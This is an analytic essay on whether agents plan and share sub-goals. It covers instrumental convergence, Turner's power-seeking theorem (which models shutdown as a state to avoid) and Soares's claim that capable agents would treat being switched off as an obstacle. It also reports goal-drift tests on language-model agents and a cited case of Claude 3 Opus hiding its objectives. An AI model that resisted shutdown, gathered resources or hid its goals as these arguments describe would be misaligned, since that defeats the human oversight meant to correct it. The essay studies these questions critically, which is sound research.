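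Similarly, many students look at universities in their last year of school because everyone around them does, or because they want to be the kind of person who goes to one. An entrepreneur may work long hours and ask for help because successful founders do. The sceptic argues that such habits look well planned because of cultural evolution. People copy those who succeed, so habits that happen to serve long-term goals spread, even if the people copying them never work out why they help.

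Most of the evidence for this account comes from introspection and everyday examples, which fit the opposite view nearly as well. The delay before the cake arrives is a problem for trial-and-error learning, but a baker can simply tell the man that cakes take a week, and he can use this belief in a plan. If he hears that the bakery will be closed next week, he will probably order from another one. A habit triggered by thoughts of cake would not by itself produce that change, but a world model would, even if he got every fact in it from other people.

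There is better evidence that people copy actions without working out the reasons for them. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some actions that did nothing. When the box was transparent, making it clear which actions were useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip those actions and the children tended to copy them. This supports the claim that people rely heavily on imitation, but the experiment involved an immediate task and didn't test long-term planning.

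The sceptical account also combines a claim about where planning comes from with a claim about what it consists of. Children learn long division from teachers, and they still calculate when they use it. Similarly, a person might learn from her parents to list her options and imagine how each would turn out. Her planning would then be both socially learned and a search through a world model. To establish the second, more radical claim, the sceptic has to show that people who seem to plan far ahead don't use predictions about the distant outcome at all.

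An experiment could test this by extending the devaluation test over several weeks. Volunteers would run an unfamiliar simulated farm where crops take a month to grow. One group would watch a successful player without any explanation of her choices. Another would learn how the soil, weather and market work without seeing anyone play. Halfway through, the experimenters would announce that the main crop will be worthless at harvest. Volunteers planning with a world model should change what they do that same day, while those following a copied routine should carry on until they see someone do something else. If even the group taught how the farm works carried on, and the experimenters had checked that everyone understood the announcement, the sceptic would have a strong case.

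The experiments with two choices in a row show that people can adjust an early action when a later reward changes. But they cover only a couple of steps, and the sceptic's claim is about plans that take weeks or years.

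## Do different final goals call for the same sub-goals?

People with different goals often begin with the same steps. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world may both start by saving money and looking after their health. If this holds for agents in general, an observer could predict some of an agent's sub-goals without knowing its final goal.

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that highly capable AI systems with different final goals would share some sub-goals. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone destroys it, gives it another goal or takes away its steel. It therefore has reason to protect itself, keep its goal and gather resources. It also has reason to improve itself, since a more intelligent machine could make more paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental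 convergence thesis in 2012, and his list of shared sub-goals also includes better technology. Wentworth and Lorell hope that shared needs will lead agents to stay out of one another's way. Bostrom fears conflict, because people use matter and energy that a powerful agent could put to other uses.

### Useful things and things worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and that such agents will probably pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take up his time and he would probably fail. If a fortune were worth 100 to him, the time spent trying were worth 20, and he had a one in ten chance of success, trying would leave him 10 worse off on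 average.

Agents also have more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Some people reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human). Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so people who reply this way are assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks of the kind Thorstad describes, which matter only to an agent that cares about the people it would rob. But a more capable agent would probably need less time and fail less often, whatever it wanted.

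### A fork in the road

Suppose an agent comes to a fork and can't turn back once it chooses a road. The left road leads to town A, and the right road leads to a junction where the agent can choose between town B and town C. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat the values of the three towns as independent draws from one distribution. Each town is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a two-in-three chance that the agent should go right. With ten towns beyond the junction instead of two, the chance rises to ten in eleven.

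An agent that looks only one step ahead has no such preference, because it compares A with the junction itself. If the junction's value comes from the same distribution as A's, each is better half the time.

Agents with longer horizons fall in between. Suppose the agent receives a reward each day for being where it is, stays for good in the town it reaches, and has a discount factor of $\gamma$ per day. If $J$ is the daily reward at the junction and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the daily rewards in the towns, it should go right when

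$$(1-\gamma)\,J + \gamma \max(B, C) > A$$

If all four rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

This is 50% for an agent that cares only about the next day, 58% when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and nearly 67% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. So the more an agent cares about the future, the easier it is to guess what it will do at the fork.

The example depends on treating the three towns as independent. If B and C were identical beach resorts, choosing between them would make no difference, and even a very patient agent would go right only half the time.

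### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the reasoning about the fork into a general theory. They define the power that an agent has in a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution of possible goals, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for being in $s$ already, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

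With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, town A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent can only stay there. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

Unlike empowerment, this measure depends on which goals the distribution contains. If every goal were "reach town A", A would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that holds without knowing the distribution, so they took any set of rewards and considered every way of assigning those rewards to the states. Suppose the rewards for the three towns are 3, 2 and 1, in some order, and the agent is so patient that a day at the junction doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the rewards. A has the highest reward in two of them, and B or C has it in the other four, so going right is best for most versions of the goal.

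For very patient agents, which care only about their long-run average reward, the theorem compares the final options that each choice leaves open, meaning the places where the agent could end up for good. One side's final options must contain a copy of the other's. This means that swapping some states in pairs, and leaving the rest alone, turns every final option on the smaller side into one on the larger side. In the fork, swapping A with B does this. Any other final options the agent has must not overlap with either side.

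The proof uses the same swap. If A is the best town under some assignment of rewards, exchanging the values of A and B makes B the best. Every assignment that favours the left road therefore has a partner that favours the right one, so the left road can't be favoured more often. Here it is favoured less often, because the right road also leads to C, which is the best town in some assignments. Turner and colleagues have another version of the theorem for agents with any discount factor, but it requires the copies to match step by step, and they concede that few environments are so regular.

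The theorem is relevant to AI because designers often model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Such a state resembles town A, while an agent that keeps running can reach many other states. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where running into a ghost ends the game and surviving leaves thousands of outcomes open. A patient player should avoid the ghost under most assignments of rewards, even though few of those assignments resemble the game's real scoring.

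Seeking power is not always the best choice. Turner and colleagues built an environment where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the move to the higher-power state is best for only a third of the possible goals. A traveller could face a similar choice between a central station with trains to three cities and a nearer station with trains to two of them. Going to the central station is a detour for anyone travelling to either of those two cities.

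### Resources from places an agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) ask whether an agent would leave alone the parts of the world it doesn't care about. They divide the world into regions and define the agent's utility as the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. Resources, which include energy, materials and technology, determine what the agent can do in each region.

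Suppose an agent wants to build a telescope that takes 10 tonnes of steel, but it has only 6. It doesn't care about the desert next door, but if it put 2 tonnes into a mine there, it would get the 2 tonnes back and 4 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a project that returns the resources put into it and produces extra a "cheap lunch". They prove that an agent does no worse by adding a cheap lunch to a plan that leaves the region unused, as long as the project uses only resources that the plan doesn't need elsewhere. If the extra steel makes the telescope possible, the agent does better by mining.

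So the agent's indifference doesn't protect the desert. In this model, the agent leaves a region alone only if it has a particular reason to, and it trades with others only while it gains more from trading than from taking what they have.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model assumes that having more resources never does harm. Gallow gives reasons to doubt this about options in general: a longer menu takes longer to read, and other people may resent someone who has more than they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could count these harms among the drawbacks of acquiring resources. Their proof would still hold, but someone would have to find out how often the gains outweigh the drawbacks in the real world.

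### Are these sub-goals all forms of better planning?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar suggest in *P₂B* that everything on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of sub-goals is a way to get more or better planning towards the agent's goal. An agent that survives with its goal unchanged can keep planning for it. One that thinks better makes better plans, and one with more money has better actions to choose from. Even looking up from a phone to find a door handle counts, because it improves the person's plan for the next few seconds.

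An obvious objection is that this is true by definition. Kokotajlo and Kumar count carrying out a plan as part of planning, along with any rules of thumb that work about as well as planning. They also count having better options as planning better. It is hard to think of anything generally useful that these definitions exclude. They accept the objection and say the idea is meant as a framework for thinking about agents and needn't be interesting on its own.

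One reader objected that it would be just as natural to call better planning a way of getting more from one's resources. Another imagined an agent that follows a table listing the best action for every situation. It doesn't plan, so it can't plan better, yet Turner's theorem applies to it. A third reader answered that anything that acts like a planner counts as one under the essay's definition. That answer saves the claim, but only by relying on the broad definition that made the claim look trivial.

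The narrower claim that better reasoning is useful for most goals doesn't hold for every agent. Turner and colleagues' measure of power assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so by that measure anyone who picks lottery numbers has the power to win. They therefore define a second measure, based on the best policy the agent knows how to find. Suppose there are five possible final states, each with a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that moves at random has a power of 1/2. If it learns how to reach three of the states, its power rises to 3/4, and if it learns how to reach all five, to 5/6. After that, the agent can gain power only by changing its situation, not by planning better.

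### What random desires favour

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He gives each possible course of events its own random value. These values are independent, have the same average, and are distributed symmetrically around it. The agent may care about how it gets something, so buying steel and mining it count as different outcomes.

He proves that, given any two plans, each is then equally likely to beat the other. For example, a plan to develop new technology has an even chance against a plan to dance the Macarena. But some biases appear when the agent has more than two plans or makes several choices in a row.

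The agent tends to choose plans that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value is an average over its outcomes, so it is less often extreme than the value of a single outcome. Suppose two plans have guaranteed results and a third is a coin flip between two other outcomes. If the outcomes' values follow a normal distribution, the coin flip is the best plan about 30% of the time, and each of the others about 35%.

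The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose later between two prizes, or take on new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Only by keeping its desires can it be sure of getting the prize it now prefers. This choice has the same structure as the fork, so we should expect it to keep its desires two times in three.

Finally, the agent tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. If it is offered one prize a day for ten days, and can either take that day's prize or wait for the next, it should wait on the first day nine times in ten.

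Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. An agent can't easily predict what it will do once it is cleverer, so improving its mind may leave more to chance. A preference for further choices can be dangerous. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with safety, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the biases that do exist at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

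One critic replied that agents could still converge on a sub-goal even if any two plans were equally likely to be the better one. Suppose an agent has 100 plans, and 99 of them begin with improving its technology. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, the best one will begin with technology 99% of the time. Gallow answered that the number of such plans makes it more likely that one of them is best, but their unpredictability makes it less likely, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The effect of unpredictability can be large. If each of the 99 plans had so many possible outcomes that its value was close to average whatever the agent desired, and the remaining plan was predictable, the remaining plan would be the best about half the time.

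Another critic objected to the assumption that the values are independent, because an agent that would love a world with a million paperclips would probably also love one with a million and one. Gallow agrees that his choice of probabilities is the right place to object, but asks what the critics would use instead. If most goals are like making paperclips, where more is always better, then most agents will want steel. If most are like delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, another of Gallow's examples, then most agents won't stop to gather resources, because that would delay the delivery.

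### What the power theorem leaves unproved

Thorstad argues that fears about AI taking over require a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many kinds of agent would seek power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. An agent can want resources without going that far. For example, most people want some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

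Turner's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is best for most assignments of rewards. The paper only conjectures that agents would also gather resources at others' expense. It defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to seek power.

Thorstad also thinks that a designer could make the theorem predict harmless behaviour. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If real agents would go, designers can easily remove the danger. If they wouldn't, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states doesn't predict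 what agents do, so it can't show that they would avoid shutdown either.

His remaining objection concerns the reassigned rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping gets the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways to reassign these numbers. But his upbringing didn't assign these values at random, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out helpful. Similarly, training doesn't randomly reassign the goals that designers intended for an AI system.

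Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They say some assignments are more likely than others, since designers try to specify good rewards, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they also suspect it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad expects a capable agent to learn decent values even from imperfect training. They disagree about how reliably training produces the intended goals, and counting assignments can't settle that.

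A defender of convergence could give up counting and return to Omohundro's argument. An agent that wants to make paperclips can't make any once it's switched off or in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, so it has a reason to avoid both. Dreamland doesn't affect that argument, but Thorstad's bank does, because the agent's other goals may give it stronger reasons to let people switch it off.

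### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Gallow's results support Bostrom's claim about keeping one's goals more strongly than they support the other claims on his list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals.

Suppose a woman has the goal of finishing a marathon, but she deliberately gives it up on Monday and stays in bed on race day. When she gave up the goal, she hadn't yet failed to achieve it. By race day she no longer had it, so staying in bed didn't neglect the means to a goal she held. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that she was never instrumentally irrational. They don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

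Critics reply that she went wrong on Monday, because she still wanted to finish the race and keeping that goal was a necessary means to finishing it. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that an agent must normally protect the means to its goals but need not protect the goal itself, because it can fail to achieve the goal only after giving it up. The critics respond that an agent is irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means, even if it hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal. For example, if she had kept her goal but torn up her race entry on Monday, she would have been irrational on Monday.

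The critics are right about when the mistake would happen, but they still need to show that dropping the goal is a mistake. Broome and Wallace's account of coherence allows an agent either to take the means or to give up the end, and she gave up the end. The critics need a further requirement to fault her, such as Bratman's demand that intentions be stable or Winikoff's rule against dropping a goal without good reason.

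Many AI researchers also derive the tendency to keep one's goals from how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or make 10 today and then change its goal and make 10 cakes a day from tomorrow. If it judges all ten days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options are worth 100, and it might do better still by adopting a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Gallow's agents judge the future by their present desires, so they tend to keep those desires.

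Southan, Ward and Semler can accept this calculation, because their argument is only about what instrumental rationality requires. Bostrom meant his thesis to cover almost any intelligent agent, including ones very unlike people. An agent that judges the future by its present goal will normally protect that goal, but an agent can be good at finding means to its ends without judging the future that way.

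## Does success at long tasks show that an agent has goals?

The arguments about shared sub-goals begin with agents that already have goals, but an observer of an unfamiliar machine first has to find out whether it has any. Success at long tasks may seem like good evidence, because a machine that spends months building a bridge looks as if it wants the bridge. In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that such a machine does want the bridge, in one sense of the word "want".

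### Soares's argument

A machine that builds a bridge will meet problems that no one could have listed in advance, such as a late steel delivery, a flood that damages the foundations or a supplier's bankruptcy. If each problem made it pursue a different result, it would never finish. Soares concludes that a machine that reliably completes long tasks must keep steering towards the same result, whatever gets in its way. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", because it describes only what the machine does and leaves open what happens inside it.

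The longer the task, the better the machine has to be at recovering from problems. Suppose it recovers from 90% of them. It will finish 59% of tasks that involve five problems, but only about 0.5% of tasks that involve fifty. To finish 60% of the longer tasks, it has to recover from 99% of problems.

Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals. Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree.

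He also thinks you can't tell from a machine's success which result it is pursuing. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. After people invented contraception, it became clear that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants. A machine trained to build bridges might similarly be pursuing something that coincided with building bridges during its training.

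Soares admits that his main claim seems almost true by definition. If so, it can't support much on its own. He also predicts that a machine good at overcoming obstacles would treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle. This prediction doesn't follow from the definition, since a machine could work around a late delivery and still stop when its owner tells it to.

### Finding the means without pursuing the end

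The main reply to Soares is that a system can work out which actions would lead to a result without trying to bring it about. A crime novelist can plan a bank robbery in detail without wanting to rob one. A chess program finds long and subtle ways to win but does nothing to stop its opponent from tipping over the board.

Soares answers that the real world is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan beforehand. Suppose a biologist has to run twenty experiments, each with three possible results, and every result affects what she should do next. A complete plan would need a branch for each of the $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) possible sequences of results. In practice, something that can reason has to respond to each result as it comes in.

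A critic replied that the biologist could ask the system for the best next step after each experiment. She would then need twenty answers instead of 3.5 billion branches, and the system still wouldn't have to want the discovery.

By Soares's definition, though, the biologist and the system together do want it, because they keep returning to it after every surprise. His critics can accept this, but they point out that the biologist controls what the pair pursues. If she asks about a different disease tomorrow, the system will help with that instead. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually concern goals that people can't change so easily.

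Some of Soares's defenders add that answering hard questions is itself a task with obstacles, so the system probably pursues some goal while it works on an answer. That seems right, but the goal could be as limited as finding a good answer, and it could end when the answer is finished. Their argument about convenience is stronger. If the biologist has to approve every step, the work goes slowly, so she has a reason to let the system deal with more of the obstacles itself. The system could gradually come to direct the work without her. This is a prediction about what people will build, and it doesn't follow from the fact that a task is long.

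### What coherence leaves open

Some researchers have tried to derive goals from the mathematics of rational choice. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can make three swaps with it, after which it has its original fruit and three fewer pennies. Proponents of coherence arguments claim that a highly capable agent would avoid such losses and therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem proves this.

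The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the conclusion would reveal nothing about goals even if it were true, because any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Take an agent's policy, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

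The agent earns 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could earn more. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, and for the agent with the fruit if the function assigns utility to having just made a swap. So maximising a utility function doesn't distinguish a bridge builder from a twitching robot.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to find a connection is to consider how long a description of the utility function must be. Suppose a robot has twenty yes-or-no sensors and two possible actions. A table of what it does in every situation has $2^{20}$ entries, or about a million. Shah's utility function has to contain the whole table, so it is no shorter than a list of the robot's behaviour. If the phrase "keeps the room at 20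 degrees" correctly predicts all million entries, we learn something from it that we don't learn from the list.

Defenders of coherence arguments add that no machine could store an arbitrary table for a complicated world, so any machine that copes with such a world must have a shorter description. But that description needn't mention a goal. "Moves a limb at random" is short and describes the twitching robot accurately. We are justified in saying that a machine has goals only if a description in terms of outcomes predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions of similar length.

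Shah himself suggests a test of this kind in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making rows of three and loses. For Shah, saying that an agent has a goal is a way to predict what it will do in new situations. The devaluation test for rats relies on the same idea.

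A reader pointed out that whoever filled in the table must have had the goal of winning. Shah agreed, but said that the goal could belong to the person who made the program rather than to the program.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence might still push agents towards goals. One discussion of Shah's essay illustrates such a force with a pretend stock market in a school. Some pupils don't care about ending up with money and trade only to make prices match their favourite numbers. Trading this way isn't a mathematical mistake, but it creates obvious opportunities for others to profit. These pupils will soon run out of money, and pupils who trade for profit will make most of the remaining trades.

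This argument depends on a market that rewards players who make money and removes those who lose it. AI developers may create a similar pressure when they train systems on long tasks and reward them for the result. That is a good reason to expect systems that steer towards outcomes, but it rests on facts about training rather than a theorem about rationality.

### What a competent agent must know

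A theorem in *General agents contain world models* starts from what an agent can do and makes no assumption that its preferences are coherent. It describes an agent's competence with two numbers. The goal depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can be relied on to reach in order. The failure rate $\delta$ says how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

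If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The agent must reach at least 90% of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth $n$, including goals with alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer".

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that anyone who can observe how the agent would act for different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

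$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a door opens half the time when someone pushes it. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51 gives an estimate of that probability within about 0.11 of the truth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives one within 0.1 if its depth is 501. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its world if it can manage very long sequences of sub-goals.

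The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose a different door opens 70% of the time, and the agent will push it ten times. An observer gives the agent a choice of two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. When $r$ is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The observer can tell from where the agent switches that the door's chance of opening is around 0.7, without looking inside the agent or asking it anything. More pushes give a more precise answer.

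The experiments used agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover fairly accurate world models. The average error fell roughly with the square root of the goal depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals reach only one step ahead. Suppose such an agent wants a door to open on the next push. It needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely. It would choose the left door whether the chances were 70% and 20% or 99% and 1%. According to the theorem, an agent can be perfect at all such goals while its behaviour puts no useful limit on what any of the probabilities could be. An agent with only one-step goals therefore doesn't need a world model.

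Neither theorem settles the case of an agent that is good at reaching one distant state and nothing else. Its goal has a depth of 1, however many steps the agent takes to reach it, and at that depth the first theorem gives no useful limit. The theorems also assume that the world has fixed rules, and that the agent sees its whole state and can get from any state to any other. These assumptions don't all hold for real bridge builders, who can't see everything or undo every accident.

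Even where the first theorem applies, it doesn't show that an agent has goals of its own. The agent in the theorem is a function that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. Someone else supplies the goal, and the same agent can pursue either a goal or its opposite. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, but not whether the agent uses the model to plan. This supports one part of Soares's argument, that success at long tasks requires an understanding of the world, but it is as consistent with the critics' obedient question-answerer as with a machine that has its own goals.

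### Many goals without one in charge

An agent could pursue a goal in everything it does and still have no single goal that directs all of its actions. A woman might plan a dinner, then a chess attack, then her tax return. Each time she starts with a goal and works out how to reach it, and she can take up almost any goal for as long as she likes. One of Soares's critics said, in programming terms, that optimisation can be a useful subroutine without being the main loop.

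Another participant in the same discussion compared many of her own goals to businesses in a market. Someone starts a business selling apple pies when pies are profitable and closes it when they aren't, and the business doesn't try to survive. A reader objected that people sell pies for money, status or their families, and that those goals do last. She replied that even lasting values often change with experience. For example, a Go player may love elegant moves for their own sake, but their sense of elegance changes as they learn which moves win.

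An agent with several separate goals can avoid wasting resources between its projects by trading those resources at a consistent rate. Suppose a woman pays £20 for a taxi on weekdays to save an hour, but on Saturdays spends an hour looking for bargains to save £5. If she gave up one taxi ride and one bargain hunt, she would have the same amount of time and £15 more. So she has a good reason to trade time for money at the same rate all week, provided that time and money matter as much to her on Saturdays as on weekdays. She can do this without making all her projects serve one end, and still care about her garden, her friends and chess separately.

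Soares's argument doesn't require the machine to have just one goal either. A machine that builds a bridge has to keep returning to the work until the bridge is finished, but it could then start on a tunnel or do nothing. His prediction that the machine will resist being switched off also requires the goal to matter more to the machine than its owner's instructions do. Another critic points out that we can't tell just from a machine having built a stadium whether it wanted one, or in what way.

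### Tests on language-model agents

When Soares wrote, AI systems were poor at long tasks. Many AI systems are now language models, programs trained to predict text, which can act as agents when a developer connects them to tools. In 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of tasks such systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other researchers have tested whether these agents stick to the goals people give them.

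Poor results alone don't show that an agent lacks goals, because it may be trying hard at something it can't do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures each model's abilities on subtasks and how fully it uses them on the whole task. Suppose a model's subtask results imply that it could succeed at the whole task 80% of the time, but it succeeds only 60% of the time. By this measure, the difference arises because the model doesn't fully use the abilities it has.

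Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep a goal under pressure. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of its budget spent on suitable stocks, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2.

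All four models drifted over 30 rounds of trading. When the instructions simply stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Calling it the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model. In another test, agents first pursued a sub-goal, such as making money to fund the real goal, and then had to switch back. The longer they had spent on the sub-goal, the more they drifted. Arike and colleagues link drift to a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the record.

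Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave a similar simulation to newer models, ten times for each test. They counted an agent's current holdings, so one with 70% of its money in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scored 0.3. In some tests, the new model took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 rounds of pressure | The newer models showed almost no drift |
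| 10 rounds after taking over from the older model, which had drifted for 30 | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal |
| 10 rounds after the older model had spent 32 on a sub-goal and 10 more trying to return to the real goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift |
| 15 rounds of seeking profit, then 10 after an edit to the instructions made low emissions the goal | The GPT and Gemini models switched, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude consistently failed to switch, as did Qwen3-235B |

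The first result fits Soares's expectation that more capable agents will stay on course better. The second suggests that, for many models, staying on course depended partly on the record they were given. In the third test, most models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones. An agent that wanted the result, in Soares's sense, would have sold them. Simple obedience to the developer's instructions doesn't explain which models resisted drift. Qwen followed those instructions better than most when a user contradicted them, yet it drifted in several of the other tests.

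The last test in the table resembles Shah's change of rules. The models that switched behaved like the program that works out its moves, and the two that failed behaved more like the program that looks them up in a table. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether those two overlooked the edit or ignored it and kept doing what they had been doing. The successful switches also support Soares's critics, because editing a few lines of text changed what the models were pursuing.

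In all these tests the researchers supplied the goals, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model has goals of its own. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus hid its real objectives even though no one had given it a strong goal to pursue. The simulations also subjected agents to social pressure more than to obstacles, so they test only part of Soares's claim.

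In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, an obstacle they had explained to the model beforehand, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress, a habit that can look like a sub-goal when the key is needed.

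They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, which could reconstruct about 70% to 75% of the squares on its map. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were right according to the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves, but many of the mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Another program predicted the model's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so the model seems to have had at least a rough plan.

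A model may not use a map that researchers can read from its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of this activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. When they did so in one layer at a time, at points like those where they had read the map, the model chose the same moves as before. Its choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all the layers at once, at certain points in the text, so they could not establish that the model used the map they had read to choose its moves.
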